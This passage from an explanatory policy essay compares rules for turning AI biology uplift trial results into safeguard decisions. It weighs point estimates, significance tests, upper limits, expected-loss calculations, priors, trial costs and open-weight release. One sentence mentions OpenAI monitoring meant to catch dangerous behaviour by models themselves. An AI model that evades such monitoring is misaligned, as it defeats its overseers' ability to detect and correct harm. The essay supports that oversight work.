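- **European Union:** The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to define measurable levels of risk and to allow a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments, but they choose the size of the margin.

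None of these rules sets a maximum uplift or a required level of confidence. The EU's safety margin comes closest to a limit on the upper end of an interval.

GovAI points out that company frameworks served as a foundation for all three sets of rules. The laws therefore leave much of the substance to the companies. If a developer's legally required framework commits it to keeping the upper end of a 95% interval below 2.8, a regulator can check whether it did, but a commitment to holistic judgement is much harder to enforce.

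Companies also keep some voluntary commitments separate from the documents they write to comply with the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said when it announced that document that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. A rule for interpreting uplift trials would be easiest to enforce if a company put it in its compliance document.

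### Four rules applied to the same results

The next table applies four possible rules to Anthropic's 2025 planning trial and Active Site's laboratory trial, using Anthropic's limit of 2.8 throughout. Anthropic did not define its ± figures, so where two answers appear, the first treats those figures as half-widths of a 95% interval and the second treats them as standard deviations.

| Rule | Add safeguards if | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Laboratory trial |
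|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | The estimated ratio is at least 2.8 | No (2.53) | No (1.70) | No (0.79) |
| Significance | The whole 95% interval is above 1 | Yes | No / yes | No |
| Upper limit | The 95% interval reaches 2.8 | Yes | Yes / no | No (ends at 2.62) |
| Expected loss | The chance that the true ratio exceeds 2.8 is high enough to justify the cost | 36% / 29% | 5% / 0.5% | 3% |

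A rule based only on the point estimate doesn't account for the amount of evidence. It clears Opus 4 whether the ratio of 2.53 came from nine people or nine thousand. If a model's true ratio were exactly 2.8, this rule would clear it about half the time.

The significance rule takes uncertainty into account but tests the ratio against the wrong value, 1 instead of 2.8. It could therefore require safeguards for a trivial effect, such as a ratio of 1.1 that is significant only because the trial was very large, and require none when a small trial estimates a ratio of 4 that isn't significant.

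For Sonnet 4, the significance and upper-limit rules give opposite results under either reading of the ± figures. The wider interval includes both 1 and 2.8, so the uplift is not significant but could exceed the limit. The narrower interval lies entirely between those values, so the uplift is significant but below the limit. More precise data can therefore change the results of the two rules in opposite directions.

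### When safeguards are worth their cost

The first three rules do not consider how harmful a mistake would be. An expected-loss rule does, and it needs four quantities:

- *q*, the probability that the model's true uplift is above the line, given the evidence
- *H*, the expected harm from a model above the line without stronger safeguards
- *L*, the part of that harm that the safeguards would prevent
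- *C*, the cost of the safeguards, including legitimate work that they block

Assume for simplicity that the safeguards prevent no harm if the model is below the line. Then:

expected loss without safeguards = *q* × *H*

expected loss with safeguards = *C* + *q* × (*H* − *L*)

Safeguards pay when the second amount is smaller. Subtracting *q* × *H* from both sides leaves:

*q* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *q* > *C*/*L*

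The developer should add safeguards when the probability of exceeding the threshold, multiplied by the loss avoided, is greater than their cost.

To calculate *q* from a trial, the developer also needs a prior, a description of how plausible each ratio was before the trial. A flat prior on the logarithm of the ratio treats equal proportional changes as equally plausible, so a ratio between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4. With that prior and *s* as the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

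*q* = 1 − Φ((ln 2.8 − ln 2.53) / *s*)

Here Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For Opus 4, the numerator is about 0.101. If the ± figures are half-widths, *s* is 0.285 and *q* is 36%. If they are standard deviations, *q* is 29%. If they are standard errors, which is the least plausible reading, *q* is 43%.

At a probability of 29%, safeguards for Opus 4 are worth their cost if they would prevent a loss at least 3.4 times as large. At 43%, the loss must be at least 2.3 times the cost. For Sonnet 4, the loss must be at least about 22 times the cost if the ± figures are interval half-widths. If they are standard deviations, it must be at least about 200 times the cost, or about 80 times after correcting for the small groups.

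Two of the simpler rules are special cases of this one. With a flat prior, the estimate exceeds the line exactly when *q* exceeds 50%, so a developer that uses the point estimate is acting as if safeguards would prevent a loss only twice their cost. The upper end of a 95% interval exceeds the line when *q* exceeds 2.5%, so a developer that uses it is acting as if the loss were 40 times the cost.

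Suppose an attack would cause $200 billion in damage, which is on the scale OpenAI counts as severe harm (hundreds of billions of dollars). Suppose also that a model above the line would raise the attack's yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points, and that safeguards would prevent half of that increase. For a model above the line, safeguards would then reduce expected losses by $100 million a year. A developer should therefore be willing to spend up to $36 million a year on safeguards if *q* is 36%, and up to $5 million if *q* is 5%.

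Safeguards can require substantial resources. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power its most capable training runs need. This monitoring is meant to detect dangerous behaviour by the models themselves, so the figure is not an estimate for biology classifiers. Anthropic described the cost of its ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable, but expects that it could not meet much stricter security standards alone.

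The sharp cutoff at 2.8 is also a simplification, because a ratio of 2.9 is hardly more dangerous than one of 2.7. A developer could instead estimate the harm avoided at every plausible ratio and compare the average with the cost of the safeguards. If harm rises in proportion to the ratio, the average plausible ratio determines the average harm avoided. For Opus 4, that ratio is between 2.6 and 3.0, depending on the ± figures. It is higher than the estimate of 2.53 because the uncertainty in the ratio extends further above the estimate than below it.

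### How the choice of prior changes the answer

A flat prior gives no weight to earlier evidence. Someone who doubts that AI helps much might start with a sceptical prior, centred on a ratio of 1. The table shows how the probability that Opus 4's true ratio exceeds 2.8 depends on the prior and on what the ± figures mean.

| Prior for the true ratio | Before the trial | After: standard deviations | After: half-widths | After: standard errors |
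|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | – | 29% | 36% | 43% |
| Centred on 1, with 95% between 1/3 and 3 | 3% | 14% | 13% | 8% |
| Centred on 1, with 95% between 1/2 and 2 | 0.2% | 3% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Centred on 2, with 95% between 1 and 4 | 17% | 18% | 19% | 18% |

The milder sceptical prior lowers the probability to 13% if the ± figures are half-widths. At that probability, safeguards are worth their cost if they would prevent a loss at least about eight times as large. With the stronger sceptical prior, the loss would have to be about 57 times the cost.

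A sceptical prior also reverses the effect of imprecision. The least precise reading gives the highest probability that Opus 4 is above the line under a flat prior, but the lowest under a sceptical one, because weak data barely change the starting belief. A developer could therefore combine a sceptical prior with a tiny trial and conclude that almost any model was safe.

For Opus 4, a prior centred on 2 is easier to defend than either sceptical prior, because Anthropic had already measured a ratio of 1.53 for the weaker Sonnet 3.7 under the same rubric. With that prior, the trial raises the probability only from 17% to 18% or 19%.

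Other evidence can enter the calculation in the same way. Suppose Anthropic judged that the specialists' reports and virology test results were three times as likely for a model above the line as for one below it. That would triple the odds and raise a probability of 18% to about 40%. A developer that relies on "holistic judgment" already makes an adjustment like this. If it published the numbers, outsiders could see which piece of evidence determined its decision.

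### Setting error rates by the cost of mistakes

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) applied similar reasoning to drug approval. A regulator can approve an ineffective drug (a false positive) or reject an effective one (a false negative). The customary one-sided test limits the chance of a false positive to 2.5% for every disease. Isakov and colleagues instead looked for the error rates that minimise the expected harm from the decision, and used American data on the burden of each disease to weight the two errors.

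In an earlier version of the analysis, Montazerhodjat and Lo found that the best false-positive rate for pancreatic cancer was 27.9%. They treated it as a terminal illness with no existing therapy, so rejecting a drug that works would be especially harmful. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best rate was below 2.5%.

In an ordinary uplift trial, a false positive leads to needless safeguards, and a developer should accept a higher false-positive rate when the possible attack is worse. The rate needs to fall as the possible harm grows in a rule-out test, where a false positive means clearing a dangerous model.

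The effect on an uplift trial can be large. Suppose that an AI system provides either no uplift or an uplift of *δ* standard errors, that both possibilities are equally likely, and that a missed effect costs *k* times as much as a false alarm. The developer minimises its expected loss by acting when the measured effect, in standard errors, exceeds:

*z* = *δ*/2 − ln(*k*)/*δ*

OpenAI's 2024 trial had 25 people per arm. For an effect of 0.79 standard deviations, *δ* is about 2.8, which gives the following error rates.

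| Cost of a missed effect relative to a false alarm | Best false-alarm rate | Resulting chance of missing the effect |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 2.5% | 20% |
| Equal | 8% | 8% |
| 10 times | 28% | 1.3% |
| 100 times | 60% | 0.1% |

Under these assumptions, the usual 2.5% rate makes sense only if a false alarm is about five times as bad as a missed danger, and a Bonferroni correction for ten tests makes sense only if it is about 50 times as bad. But OpenAI wanted a tripwire and thought a missed danger could be much worse than a false alarm.

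If missing a real effect is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best decision rule produces a false alarm more than half the time when there is no uplift. The trial is then too small to contribute much to the decision, and the developer should either add safeguards without waiting for a trial or run a larger one.

The comparison with medicine is weaker in two ways. Isakov and colleagues could use records of deaths and illness, but no comparable records exist for AI-assisted biological attacks. In drug approval, patients with the disease also suffer much of the harm from both errors, whereas with AI, the developer and its users bear the burden of safeguards while an attack would mostly harm other people. A developer that counts only its own losses will set *L* too low, which is a good reason for a regulator or another outside body to help choose it.

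### Putting a value on an attack that has not happened

An expected-loss rule requires an estimate of the loss, which is hard to make. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls its own estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical or experimental data. Google still uses them to indicate the scale of possible harm and decide which scenarios deserve attention first.

A rough estimate is often enough, because the developer only needs to know whether the loss avoided is above or below the break-even point. Suppose experts agree only that safeguards would prevent a loss between 20 and 20,000 times their cost. With the milder sceptical prior, the break-even point for Opus 4 is between about 7 and 13 times the cost, so safeguards are justified anywhere in the experts' range. For Sonnet 4, if the ± figures are standard deviations, the break-even point with a flat prior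 is 80 to 200 times the cost. This falls within the experts' range, so they would have to narrow it before the developer could decide.

A developer that bases its decision on the point estimate or the upper limit, without estimating the loss, still accepts a particular trade-off between cost and loss but leaves it unstated.

More seriously, a developer could choose a convenient prior and loss after seeing the result. It could reduce this risk by publishing the break-even probability, the prior and a range of alternatives before the trial, or by letting outsiders set them. If experts still disagree too much for the calculation to settle the decision, an upper limit is a better rule because a regulator can enforce it without agreement on the value of an avoided attack.

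### Whether safeguards could ever come off

If a policy requires proof of safety but does not specify what would count as proof, its safeguards might become permanent, because trial results are nearly always uncertain.

Once a developer states its decision rule, it can calculate how many participants its study would need. For Opus 4, if the ± figures are standard deviations and the estimated ratio stayed at 2.53, bringing the upper end of the 95% interval below 2.8 would take about 120 people per arm. If safeguards cost one-fifth of the loss they would prevent, an expected-loss rule with a flat prior would clear the model once *q* fell below 20%, which would take only about 22 people per arm.

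Developers can also make safeguards less burdensome without removing them. Anthropic's policy allows exemptions from its classifiers for trusted users, and better classifiers block harmless work less often. Both changes lower *C*, which strengthens the case for keeping the remaining protection. If a model's true uplift is above the threshold, permanent safeguards are the correct result.

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The expected-loss rule partly supports this, because a rival's model lowers *L*. To avoid a race to the bottom, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and ensure that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk.

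### Trials that finish after the next release

Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Participants in Active Site's trial worked for eight weeks, and companies launched four new frontier models in that time. One of the trial's senior researchers, writing for METR, thinks it is impractical to run a trial for every release and proposes running one about every six months. Developers would still run benchmarks on each model, and the trials would show how well those benchmarks predict what people can do.

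This schedule would suit Anthropic's policy, since a trial every six months could inform at least every second Risk Report. It would also spread the cost. The METR researcher estimates that the laboratory trial's $1.9 million cost is comparable to the cost of developing leading biology benchmarks, about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy, although each extra arm needs enough participants to give a useful estimate.

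A trial is worth paying for if it could change an expensive decision. In the example above, suppose safeguards cost $20 million a year and *q* is 36%. The safeguards are worth having because *q* is above the break-even point of 20%, but there is a 64% chance that they are unnecessary. A trial that showed with certainty whether they are needed would save an average of $12.8 million a year. A real trial is worth less, and one too small to move *q* below 20% is worth nothing for this decision.

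According to the METR researcher, skilled staff are a bigger obstacle than money. A team of four worked on the laboratory trial for more than a year. Trials of expert teams working on new kinds of weapon would be even harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define. The researcher recommends starting pilots now.

Testing every six months makes sense only if a developer can correct a mistake. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can tighten safeguards within days if a trial finds more uplift than expected. By then the extra risk will have lasted a few months, which may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The proposal does not apply when a developer cannot reverse a release or when even a few months of exposure would be too dangerous.

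Open-weight models are the clearest example of an irreversible release. Suppose a model's published weights would remain useful to attackers for five years, while a company would correct a mistake with a closed model after six months. Releasing the weights would expose the public for ten times as long, so if the yearly harm is the same, withholding them would avoid ten times the loss. If precautions cost the same in both cases, a 2% chance that the open-weight model is above the threshold would justify as much caution as a 20% chance for the closed model. A developer planning to publish weights therefore needs its trial results before release, even if that means a delay.

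For closed models, correcting a mistake quickly also depends on having safeguards ready. The METR researcher estimates that recent classifiers took teams of engineers months to build, and recommends that companies develop and test such classifiers before a trial shows they are urgently needed. Using them early would also help developers make them block fewer harmless scientific questions.
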